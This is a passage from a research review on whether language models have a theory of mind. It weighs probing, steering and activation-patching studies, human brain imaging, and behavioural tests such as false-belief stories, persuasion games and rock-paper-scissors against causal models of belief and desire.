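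Steele and colleagues found that belief was not distinct from the other contexts. This is a little surprising because beliefs have an unusual logical property. Someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same person. But the study included no such examples, so it doesn't show whether models handle this property correctly.

The shared directions may also do less than the paper's title suggests. Each of these texts gives only two colours, one real and one not, so a switch that meant "give the colour that isn't real" would work for paintings, beliefs and dreams without distinguishing between them. When the researchers used texts that contrast what Alice used to believe with what she believes now, they found separate routers with no transfer between them. The researchers leave open whether a belief and a painting would also need separate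 routers if both appeared in the same text.

Simple averages failed here, although they had worked for Sahin and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along the average difference between the painting and reality changed 58% of answers, as many as swapping along a random direction did. Using four trained directions instead changed all of them. The claim about shared contexts therefore depends more on the training procedure than the claim about Alice and the photograph does.

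Another experiment matters because theory of mind includes predicting behaviour as well as reporting beliefs. Qwen2.5-3B was given a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions that fully controlled the model's colour answer had no effect on its choice of person, which a different set of directions controlled. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour directions changed the choice of person in 49% of cases.

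This task involved no beliefs, but if the same split exists for beliefs, changing a model's answer about what Anna thinks might not change its prediction of what she will do. Neither paper by Steele and colleagues tests models' predictions of what a character will do.

### Damaging models and watching them learn

If models answer belief questions with general machinery, damaging that machinery should also harm other abilities. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), Wu, Guo and colleagues looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that most affect answers to false-belief stories. Of these, they spared the ones that matter most for ordinary text and overwrote the others, at most five in every 100,000 of the model's parameters. Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's stories and controls fell from 62% to 49%.

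The damage also affected tasks that don't involve beliefs. Models became worse at repeating a passage, and most did worse on a broad test of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the way most current models encode the position of each word. In Jamba, a model that encodes positions differently, they found no parameters with this effect.

A model that can no longer track word positions will do poorly on almost any story. These results show that belief answers depend on general machinery, but they can't rule out more specific machinery. The drops in performance are also probably exaggerated, because the researchers tried many levels of damage on each model and reported the one with the worst result.

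Some individual scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that these parameters support theory of mind. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, damaging them raised the score on false-belief stories about unexpected contents from 87.5% to 96%, but lowered it from 41% to 17% on the matching controls where the container was open. The damaged model seems to have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were.

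Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of the Olmo2 and Pythia models from different stages of training to see the order in which abilities appear. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The largest Olmo2 model they tested (13 billion parameters) generally learned to say where the object was, and who had moved it, before it did well on false beliefs like David's.

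We would expect that order if belief answers build on a general ability to follow events, though one ability can come before another without supporting it. The model's mistakes are more informative. When the prompt ended with what Marta "thinks", the model favoured the garage, although she had put the wine in the fridge herself. It was also poor at identifying who had put the object in its first location (David, in this story).

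A model would make the mistake about Marta if the word "thinks" pushed it away from the current facts no matter who was thinking. The router that Steele and colleagues describe could in principle work this way. But Rivière and colleagues looked only at outputs, so nobody has shown that a router causes the error.

### The dispute about the human brain

Sahin and colleagues contrast their findings with research on people, which many scientists interpret as evidence for brain areas dedicated to thinking about minds. The main evidence comes from the photograph task, in which researchers scan people while they read false-belief stories and false-photograph stories, then subtract the activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, the areas that remained included the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, roughly above and behind the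 ears, and parts of the midline. The right temporoparietal junction is the area scientists most often describe as specialised for other people's thoughts.

That description is disputed, because activity in or near the same area also rises when something unexpected catches a person's attention. One study had found that the two functions shared a region. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, suspected that blurry images had caused the apparent overlap. They used higher-resolution scans and argued that the regions are neighbouring but distinct.

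Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, scanned people during five tasks involving social judgement, attention and memory, and found some support for both sides. One part of the right temporoparietal junction was active in all five tasks, while other parts responded specifically to particular tasks, including one that responded to attributing beliefs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes earlier work that linked the area to perspectives in general, whether or not they belong to a mind.

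The human and machine results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the methods measure different things. Subtracting brain activity during false-photograph tasks from activity during false-belief tasks removes whatever the two tasks share and leaves the differences. Correlating the scores of attention heads, as Sahin and colleagues do, highlights what the tasks share. A brain or language model with both general and specialised parts would look specialised under the first method and general under the second.

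A worry similar to the one about blurry images applies to attention heads. A head is a fairly large unit, so two tasks could use the same one for different purposes. The steering results are the best evidence against this, because directions from one task also work in another, though only partly in most cases.

### Less than theory of mind, or how models do it

One interpretation is that these results weaken the claim that models have a theory of mind. Heads that also respond to a copied Python list can't be specific to reasoning about minds, because a list has no thoughts. If a model can solve the Sally and Anne story with the same parts it uses for lists, its success shows that it can keep an old version of the facts separate from a new one, but is little evidence of whether it understands people.

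The other interpretation is that models track beliefs using this general machinery. Anyone who understands Sally's mistake has to keep what she believes separate from what is true and choose the right one for each question. Using the same machinery for photographs doesn't mean the model isn't tracking Sally's belief, just as a person who uses ordinary addition to count votes is still counting votes. The definition of theory of mind doesn't require separate machinery.

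The second interpretation seems to be the better account of what theory of mind requires. A system's use of general machinery is no reason to deny that it has the ability. But the deflationary argument does show that the standard test is weaker evidence than it seemed, because a system could pass it with a good method for handling outdated information and very little knowledge of how beliefs work.

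A photograph is out of date if someone took it before the scene changed, but to know whether Alice's belief is out of date, a reader has to consider what she could see, what other people told her and what she might have guessed. Her belief also combines with what she wants to produce an action, which a photograph doesn't do. A model could use general machinery to store and retrieve Alice's belief and still need something more specific to work out what she believes.

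Sahin and colleagues say they have not ruled out circuits specific to beliefs, or very abstract templates that happen to fit their simple stories. Their patches replaced each head's output only at the end of the prompt, when the model may already have computed that Alice missed the move. Any machinery specific to what people see and know would probably act earlier, at the words that describe Alice driving away.

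## The case that neither kind of evidence tests for a theory of mind

Some researchers think "theory of mind" means a causal model in which what people see and hear shapes their beliefs, and their beliefs combine with their desires to produce their actions. A language model can keep Sally's belief separate from the facts, and report the right one when asked, without having any account of what makes Sally act. A correct answer about Sally tests one prediction of the causal model, and a belief decoded from activations is at most one of its variables.

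### What a causal model does

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of a theory of mind in which belief and desire are two causes of action. The model runs forwards to predict an action and backwards to infer what caused it.

Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. A closed box stands beside him, and across the room is a basket that he believes holds apples. If he thinks the box holds only oranges, he will probably walk to the basket. If we see him walk there, we can infer that he probably thinks the box holds only oranges. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

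P(belief, given the action and desire) ∝ P(action, given the belief and desire) × P(belief)

Suppose Jason is equally likely to believe that the box holds only apples, only oranges or both, and would cross the room with probability 90% if he expected only oranges and 10% otherwise. If he crosses, the probability that he expects only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. Psychologists call inferring a belief from an action in this way inverse planning.

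Chandra and colleagues add that a theory of mind is more general than any one model of this kind, just as the theory of electromagnetism is more general than any one circuit diagram. Someone with a theory of mind can build a model for any number of people in any situation. By that standard, a probe for Noor's belief about the milk detects part of a model of one situation.

In 2000, Bloom and German argued that the false-belief task requires skills other than theory of mind, and that theory of mind need not include reasoning about false beliefs. A toddler who fetches the toy her father is reaching for may understand what he wants without realising that he could be wrong about where it is.

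Both of their arguments show that a system can have theory of mind without passing the task. We need other arguments to show that a system can pass without having it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that people tend to look for things where they last saw them. Anyone who has noticed this can predict what Sally will do without considering her beliefs or desires. Hu and colleagues suggest an even cruder shortcut. If someone moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

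### Matching answers or matching computations

According to Hu and colleagues, people who say that a model "has" theory of mind could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model answers questions about mental states as humans do. A stronger claim is that it reaches those answers by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation inverts a causal model.

This explains some of the disagreement over the altered stories. Researchers who report success are mostly making the weakest claim, while those who report failures mostly want to show that the computation differs from ours, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computation, because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also repeat Ullman's warning about developers training models on the tests.

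Training can raise scores quickly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen models on 3,200 questions about who believes what. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, went from 24% to 86% on questions with four levels of belief (what Anne thinks Beth thinks Charles thinks Dan thinks), although its training questions had at most three. GPT-4o scored 46% on the same questions. A slightly larger model improved from 41% to 79% on a related test while its written reasoning became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues suggest that models can solve such tests without simulating anyone's mental states step by step. They may be right, but a model could also track beliefs in its activations without writing them down, and shorter written reasoning doesn't rule this out.

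Hu and colleagues call for more research into the computations inside models, but they warn that it can't replace a definition of theory of mind. If theory of mind only requires keeping a character's version of the facts separate from reality, probing and patching studies have already found much of it. If it requires a causal model, researchers also need to look for desires and goals, and to test how these combine with beliefs. Hu and colleagues suggest using existing models of inverse planning to guide this search.

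Psychologists disagree about how people understand one another's mental states. Some think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others think we read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. If either turned out to be the main method, the strongest of the three claims would be false of people as well.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid this difficulty by testing whether a language model has the properties of any theory, without requiring it to reason as people do. A theory of mind should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract enough to apply to different situations. It should also be consistent, using the same model of the mind to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

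In their first test, Jason has a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, but Jason can't see inside and may be wrong about what either one holds. He likes at least one of the fruits. Combining nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of desires and nine pairs of actual contents gives 243 questions about which container he will open. The actual contents should not affect the answer.

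The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a rule-based planner that weighs Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and with simpler planners that ignore some of these. They then repeated the test at a film festival. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and instead of a near and a far container there is a film in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so the character can't see both. Muchovej and colleagues report these levels of agreement:

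| What the planner considers | Agreement with GPT-4o: fruit | Agreement with GPT-4o: films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Cost only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

The 87.2% is hard to interpret because the full planner chooses the box 85% of the time, so always answering "box" would match it almost as often as GPT-4o did. But the other figures imply that GPT-4o did better than that. The cost-only planner always chooses the box, so GPT-4o's agreement with it implies that GPT-4o answered "box" 180 times and "basket" 63 times. To agree with the full planner on 212 questions, GPT-4o must have chosen the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where Jason has a reason to cross the room, and in 29 cases where he doesn't.

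On the film questions, GPT-4o sent the character to the later film in all 36 cases where the planner did, but also in 97 of the other 207. All its disagreements were in that direction, as if waiting an hour and a half hardly mattered. Some of these answers may be reasonable. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance film, and might well wait for a pure action film. This situation arises in 18 of the 243 questions, so the two tests are not quite as equivalent as Muchovej and colleagues intended.

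They also compared GPT-4o's answers about fruit directly with its answers about films, which doesn't require assuming that the full planner is right. If one theory produced both sets of answers, the correlations between them should be close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

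Beliefs carried over much better than desires. False-belief tests and most probes mostly test beliefs, so a model could do well on both while handling desires badly.

To test consistency, the researchers told GPT-4o what Jason did and asked what he must have believed and wanted. They then checked whether GPT-4o, given those beliefs and desires, would predict the same action. An inference could pass even if a person wouldn't make it. GPT-4o passed in 10 of 18 cases for fruit and 16 of 18 for films when it had to infer both beliefs and desires. Picking mental states at random would pass about half the time, because every combination leads to one of two actions.

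Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences. The fruit result fits that conclusion, as does a stricter comparison using Bayes' rule, in which the correlations for fruit were around zero or below. The score of 16 out of 18 for films doesn't fit it. That score seems more consistent with GPT-4o having a narrow model that works for one kind of situation, which the consistency test was meant to check for.

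GPT-4o is also an old model now. The researchers tested its May 2024 version in November 2024 and tested no other models. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but accept that later ones could develop a theory of mind.

### Predicting a player and beating it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, criticise false-belief tests for a different reason. They argue that the tests measure what they call *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, but that a system that deals with people needs *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt its own behaviour to theirs.

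Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move for 100 rounds. If it always plays rock, the best reply is always paper. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the researchers measure how much a player falls short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (best possible points − points earned) / number of rounds

Playing at random gives a regret of about 1.

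| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly when asked, but played only slightly better than random. The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played very well, but more than a third of its predictions were wrong. We can therefore infer little about a model's performance on one measure from a good score on the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap.

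The gap may have little to do with theory of mind. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3-70B what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program. A player that knows its opponent will play rock and still doesn't choose paper has trouble choosing moves. The simple program, which mostly counts past moves, beat most of the language models without representing anyone's beliefs, so success against such a predictable opponent isn't enough to show theory of mind. The DeepSeek model's regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own moves.

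Riemer and colleagues do not require a successful player to have a model of its partner. They define an ability by the problem it solves, and argue that systems with and without explicit models can produce the same behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues disagree because they consider the causal model essential. The two groups agree only that false-belief tests measure the wrong thing.

### Persuasion and teamwork in later models

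Moore and colleagues tested newer models on a task that needs both prediction and action. A persuader must get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. The target is a program that chooses rationally based on its information and preferences. In one version the persuader can see both, and in the other it has to ask about them.

When players could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model lost mainly because it rarely asked the target what it knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues infer that people have a causal model of others and that language models lack one.

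A follow-up makes that inference doubtful. When the researchers made o1-preview choose on each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of 20 games with the information hidden. Evidently it could use the answers once it had them, but it did not tend to ask without a prompt. That is a real weakness in a conversation, but a narrower one than having no causal model.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, as teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows some things the others don't, and can send few messages. An agent might need to open a fridge and make sure a teammate elsewhere finds out. On the harder tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task, although the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their teammates knew.

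Those two figures exaggerate the gap, because the 45% is an average over single attempts and the matching figure for completing the tasks is about 5%. The gap often disappeared on the easier tasks. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of them but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The researchers also generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that models had failed to complete, which would lower the scores for completing tasks more than the scores for answering questions.

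The individual failures are more informative. Of the 40 the researchers examined, 37 were coordination failures, such as an agent opening the fridge and never telling the teammate who needed to know. Poor navigation is unlikely to explain these failures, since the researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had the same information.

### Whether the standard is too strict

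An obvious reply is that we credit other people with theory of mind because of how they behave, without first testing them on hundreds of questions. Riemer and colleagues would answer that we can generalise from a friend's behaviour because we expect one consistent process of reasoning behind it, and that Llama-2's play shows why we can't assume this of a language model. That seems right, but it isn't an argument against behavioural evidence in general. Muchovej and colleagues also use only a model's answers, but they collect more of them and check whether they are consistent with each other.

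A stricter objection is that some people would fail these tests. In the persuasion game with hidden information, people lost 71% of the time, and some lost all five of their games. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions, but a model's defenders could say the same about its failures. Muchovej and colleagues report no human scores on their tests, so we don't know whether people would come close to the near-perfect correlations the researchers expected of GPT-4o.

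Partial abilities can also be real. Chandra and colleagues treat a three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs as having a different theory of mind from an adult's, and they want a way to describe exactly what the child's theory lacks. Muchovej and colleagues also accept that theories of mind differ between children and adults, and between humans and other primates. GPT-4o might then have a limited theory of mind that works fairly well for beliefs but poorly for desires.

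This reply works only if the limited ability is consistent across situations. A three-year-old's mistakes should follow from a theory with a known gap, so that we could predict them in a new situation. GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films only moderately well, which suggests a collection of separate habits more than a single limited theory. However, the evidence comes from two small tasks, and the film task differs from the fruit task in more than its wording.

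### What would count as proof

The sides disagree partly because they are waiting for different results.

| Who | What would count |
|---|---|
| Kosinski | Correct answers to new stories and all their controls |
| Muchovej and colleagues | Predictions and inferences that fit together and carry over between equivalent situations, whether or not they resemble a person's |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence that a model uses the same computation as people, including in unfamiliar situations |
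| Riemer and colleagues | Good decisions with unfamiliar partners over long interactions, by whatever means |

Decoded beliefs could contribute to the second and third of these if researchers tested how beliefs combine with desires. Suppose an edit to a model's activations changes Jason's belief about the box from "apples" to "oranges", while he still thinks the basket holds apples. If the model has a causal theory, it should predict that he will cross the room to the basket if he dislikes oranges, but stay by the box if he likes them. If it predicts that he will go to the basket in both cases, the edit has probably just made the word "basket" more likely.

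## Whether decoded beliefs are stable and used by the model

If a language model tracks what Noor believes, a probe should still detect the signal for that belief after a rewording that doesn't change the story, and the model should use that signal when it answers. Zhu and colleagues found the signal using a single wording of the prompt. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 other models and then changed the wording.

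### Twelve models

Like Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues took their stories from BigToM and gave each statement two labels, oracle (whether it is true) and protagonist (whether the story's protagonist would think it is true). They probed the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Half of the models came from the Pythia family, whose training text is public, and half were versions of Meta's Llama-2.

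The oracle probes' accuracy quickly approached 100% in the larger models and reached 95% even in Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. Yet Pythia-70M answered only 41% of the false-belief questions correctly, which is worse than guessing between the two options. High oracle accuracy evidently requires very little understanding of the story.

The protagonist probes were less accurate and worked only from the middle layers onwards. They reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Llama-2 probably did better because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text. A linear rule that treats what Noor saw and which milk the statement names as separate cues can reach at most 75%. Llama-2-13B's score is higher than that, so its activations probably contain something that combines the two cues. Pythia-12B's score could be reached without such a combination.

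Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, raised protagonist accuracy most in the smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference in Llama-2-70B. The Pythia gain is probably less impressive than it sounds, because the fine-tuned model only matched Pythia-12B, at about 60%. A 26-point gain would mean that the base model had scored around 34%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues found scores below 50% in early layers and attributed them to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental features of its training examples. When they stopped training one model's probes after fewer than ten steps, the scores returned to chance. Some of the Pythia gain may therefore reflect less overfitting rather than a better representation of Noor's belief.

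### What the controls rule out

A probe for the largest model has thousands of adjustable weights, enough to fit accidental patterns in a fairly small set of stories. Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls to check for this.

In one check, the researchers randomly shuffled the protagonist labels among the texts, then trained and tested the probes again. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this kind of check, which measures selectivity, the gap between the scores on real and shuffled labels. The Llama-2 probes scored well on the real labels and at chance on the shuffled ones. The Pythia probes scored too low on the real labels to leave a clear gap.

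The shuffled labels can't support Bortoletto and colleagues' conclusion that the probes capture "structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations", because no probe can predict random labels for texts it hasn't seen. A probe that had learned only to detect the word "not" would also drop to chance, since shuffling breaks the link between that word and the label as thoroughly as the link between Noor's belief and the label.

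The other control reduced the number of weights in the probes. The researchers trained probes on only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most. A fairly small number of components generally preserved most of the accuracy, so the probes weren't just relying on small chance patterns across thousands of activation values. But the texts could easily differ mainly in features such as whether the story ends with "does not see" and which milk the statement names, so this control doesn't rule out probes that rely on wording.

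That leaves open the possibility that the model follows a rule without representing belief. The rule could be that the correct statement names the first milk if the story says "does not see", and the second milk otherwise. This rule combines the two cues, so it could take a linear probe past 75%. Because every BigToM story follows the same template, the rule would also give the right label in all four combinations of story and statement, without any information about what Noor thinks. Neither control changes the stories, so neither can distinguish the rule from a belief. A useful test would be a story in which Noor misses the swap but her coworker tells her about it afterwards. The rule would still predict oat milk, although Noor would now believe the pitcher contains almond milk.

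### The same story in other words

Bortoletto and colleagues changed the prompt in four ways, none of which alters what Noor believes.

| Change to the prompt | Protagonist probes for Llama-2 |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally less accurate |
| An unrelated statement, such as "The water valve is closed", added to the one about Noor | Less accurate in every model |
| "In the end" at the start of the statement | Generally less accurate |
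| A sentence in the story giving Noor's initial belief | More accurate |

The oracle probes stayed accurate throughout, dropping only slightly, to about 95%, when the researchers added the unrelated statement. The result for "In the end" surprised the researchers, who had expected it to help because the pitcher contains oat milk at the start of the story but not at the end. The sentence about Noor's initial belief probably helped because the model no longer had to infer what she believed at first, only whether she had changed her mind.

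Bortoletto and colleagues found that changes in wording weakened the internal belief signal, even when it was measured before the model produced any words. This is evidence against the view that models fail altered stories only because they don't use a belief they have represented correctly. If that were the only cause, a change of wording might spoil the answer but should not affect the signal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models' representations are brittle, as their behaviour is.

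The unrelated statement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the paper's example, the sentence about the water valve comes after the one about Noor. Attention doesn't read from later words, so the added sentence can't have changed the signal at the end of the sentence about Noor. But the probe reads the last token, which is now in the sentence about the valve. The probe's lower accuracy means the model didn't carry the signal forward to that position in a form the probe could read, although it did carry the oracle signal forward. The random tokens and "In the end" don't have this problem, because they come before the words about Noor.

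The researchers also don't specify whether they trained new probes for each version of the prompt. If they reused the old ones, accuracy might have dropped because the signal had moved to another direction, not because it had faded. Rewording a prompt can move a direction a long way. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied how models represent being tested, using the difference between average activations on prompts that present a task as a test and on prompts that present it as ordinary use. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

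If belief directions move that much, an old probe could fail on a new prompt that contains the information just as clearly. This would only partly count in the model's favour, because its later layers also have to read the signal and would have the same difficulty unless they could read it along either direction.

The evidence therefore counts against the failures arising only at the output, but it doesn't show how much earlier processing contributes. Bortoletto and colleagues didn't report the models' answers under the same four changes, so we can't tell whether the models answered incorrectly on the same stories where the signal weakened. Their changes also don't affect the correct answer, whereas Ullman's transparent bag reverses it.

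### A vector for belief, or for the right answer

Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to strengthen the signal with a method called contrastive activation addition. It needs a set of stories, each with a right and a wrong answer. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the activations for the two answers:

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer)]

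Here *N* is the number of stories and *a* is the residual stream at that layer. While the model answers a new question, the researchers add α × v to the residual stream at every position after the prompt, where α sets the strength. This takes less computation than the method Zhu and colleagues used. For Llama-2-70B, it needs 80 vectors, one per layer, instead of 5,120 probes, one per attention head.

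The table gives the share of pairs in which a model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief story correctly, before and after steering. All steering vectors came from Forward Belief stories.

| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35% → 66% | 37% → 55% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
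| Llama-2-70B | 78% → 95% | 48% → 73% | 32% → 83% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

The identical scores for Llama-2-7B are suspicious. Without steering, it also scored exactly 44% on both the true-belief and the false-belief stories in all three tasks. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this pattern if the right letter were the same for both stories in each pair. Some Pythia models show the same pattern, at 44% without steering and 54% when Bortoletto and colleagues steered them with the older method. A score of around 50% for getting both stories right is therefore weak evidence that a model can do these tasks, and the gain in Llama-2-7B may only be a switch from one letter to the other.

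Llama-2-13B-chat's rise from 47% to 91% is much too large for that. Steered at one layer and one strength, the model got 97% of the true-belief stories and 94% of the false-belief stories right. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' steering of Mistral, the new vector helped with both kinds of story. The vector is the same for every story, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. The model must already have had the information that separates the two kinds of story, and the vector increased that information's effect on the model's answers.

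The scores for other models are harder to compare. The researchers often used a different layer or strength for the true-belief, false-belief and combined scores, which suggests that they kept the best setting for each. They also report no comparison with a random vector.

In their view, the vector isolates the direction for "taking the perspective of another agent", but the way the method works suggests something less specific. When Chulo and Joshi repeated it with Gemma-3-4B, the outdated belief was the right answer in half of the stories and the wrong one in the other half, so any difference between outdated and current beliefs should mostly cancel out in the average. The right answers still have their correctness in common. The vector might therefore encode Noor's perspective, or just agreement between an answer and the story.

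Researchers could test whether a steering vector represents Noor's perspective or correct answers by asking steered models what the pitcher really contains after she has missed the swap. A vector for her perspective should push the models towards oat milk, which she believes is in the pitcher, while a vector for correct answers should keep them on almond milk, which is actually there.

The results on the other tasks suggest that the vector depends at least partly on how the answers are worded. Backward Belief uses the same answer sentences as Forward Belief, and the steered chat models did well on it. Forward Action asks what Noor will do, so its answers are quite different, and steering helped much less.

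To show that steering did no harm elsewhere, Bortoletto and colleagues also report results for control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes her coffee. But all 24 of these scores, for 12 models before and after steering, are identical to the scores for ordinary true-belief stories. Since the stories are supposed to be different, one set of results has probably replaced the other by mistake.

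Chulo and Joshi's own results were much weaker. With the answer letters shuffled, steering corrected 217 of 1,000 false-belief answers. The net gain was only 142 correct answers, so steering must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong.

### Training the signal instead

A model can also have information about someone's mind without acting on it. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, give the example of a model that correctly infers that the other side in a negotiation wants firewood, then offers water. To find where in the model such information is, they had one copy of a model read a dialogue. They then transferred its activations at one layer to a second copy, which had not seen the dialogue, and asked the second copy what a speaker believed, wanted or intended.

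In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on one speaker's desires peaked at 41% with activations from layer 2 and fell to 2% by layer 24. The ordinary model scored 40%. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that information about mental states is concentrated in the early layers, but Bortoletto and colleagues found protagonist beliefs only from the middle layers onwards.

The two findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. Early activations are still close to the original words, so the second copy receives something like the dialogue itself and can work out the answer in its own layers. Activations from layer 0 were enough for a score of 37%. A linear probe can't work out the answer, so it succeeds only after the model has done so. The second copy may score low on activations from late layers just because it can't read them.

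The researchers then added small trainable components called adapters to the early layers of the first copy. They trained the adapters on labelled dialogues until the second copy gave better answers about the speakers' mental states. The paper calls this steering, but it is closer to ordinary training than to adding a fixed vector. With activations from layer 24, accuracy on the same speaker's desires rose from 2% to 51%. Human judges' ratings of how well the model's negotiation replies took mental states into account also rose, from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1.

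A model can use better information about what people want when its activations contain it. But the training supplied much of that information, or at least made it far easier to read, so the result provides little evidence about whether the original model uses whatever belief signals it has. The task also concerns what negotiators want and know about each other, and doesn't isolate false beliefs.

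### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the requirements for a model's *own* beliefs, which they describe as internal tags that mark sentences as true or false.

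A model that tracks Noor's belief must represent it as true that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, even though her belief isn't the model's own. The prompts that Bortoletto and colleagues print put the statement in this form: "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk." The protagonist label therefore records whether the whole sentence is true, while the oracle label records only whether it names the milk actually in the pitcher. So the requirements fit the protagonist probes better than the oracle probes, even though Bortoletto and colleagues treat the oracle label as the model's own belief.

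Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The protagonist probes partly meet this criterion, with about 80% accuracy for Llama-2-13B. But many other properties can coincide with truth in any one dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that detected the truth of common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The protagonist probes might fail in the same way, because the two versions of their stories differ mainly in whether Noor "sees" or "does not see" something.

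The protagonist probes do worse on coherence. Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the decoded belief unchanged, but adding "In the end" made the probes less accurate. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so coherence is a matter of degree. It also requires a probe that marks "Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk" as true to mark its negation as false, and to handle two such statements joined by "and". The four changes to the prompt don't test these logical combinations.

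Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. BigToM offers some evidence of this, since a single probe covers stories about milk, mangoes and sailing. But these stories share a template, and Prakash and colleagues found that the pointer to an answer had quite different directions in BigToM and in their own stories. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with truth, whose direction can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that researchers find hard to decode. A lack of uniformity is therefore a weaker objection to a decoded belief than evidence that the model doesn't use it.

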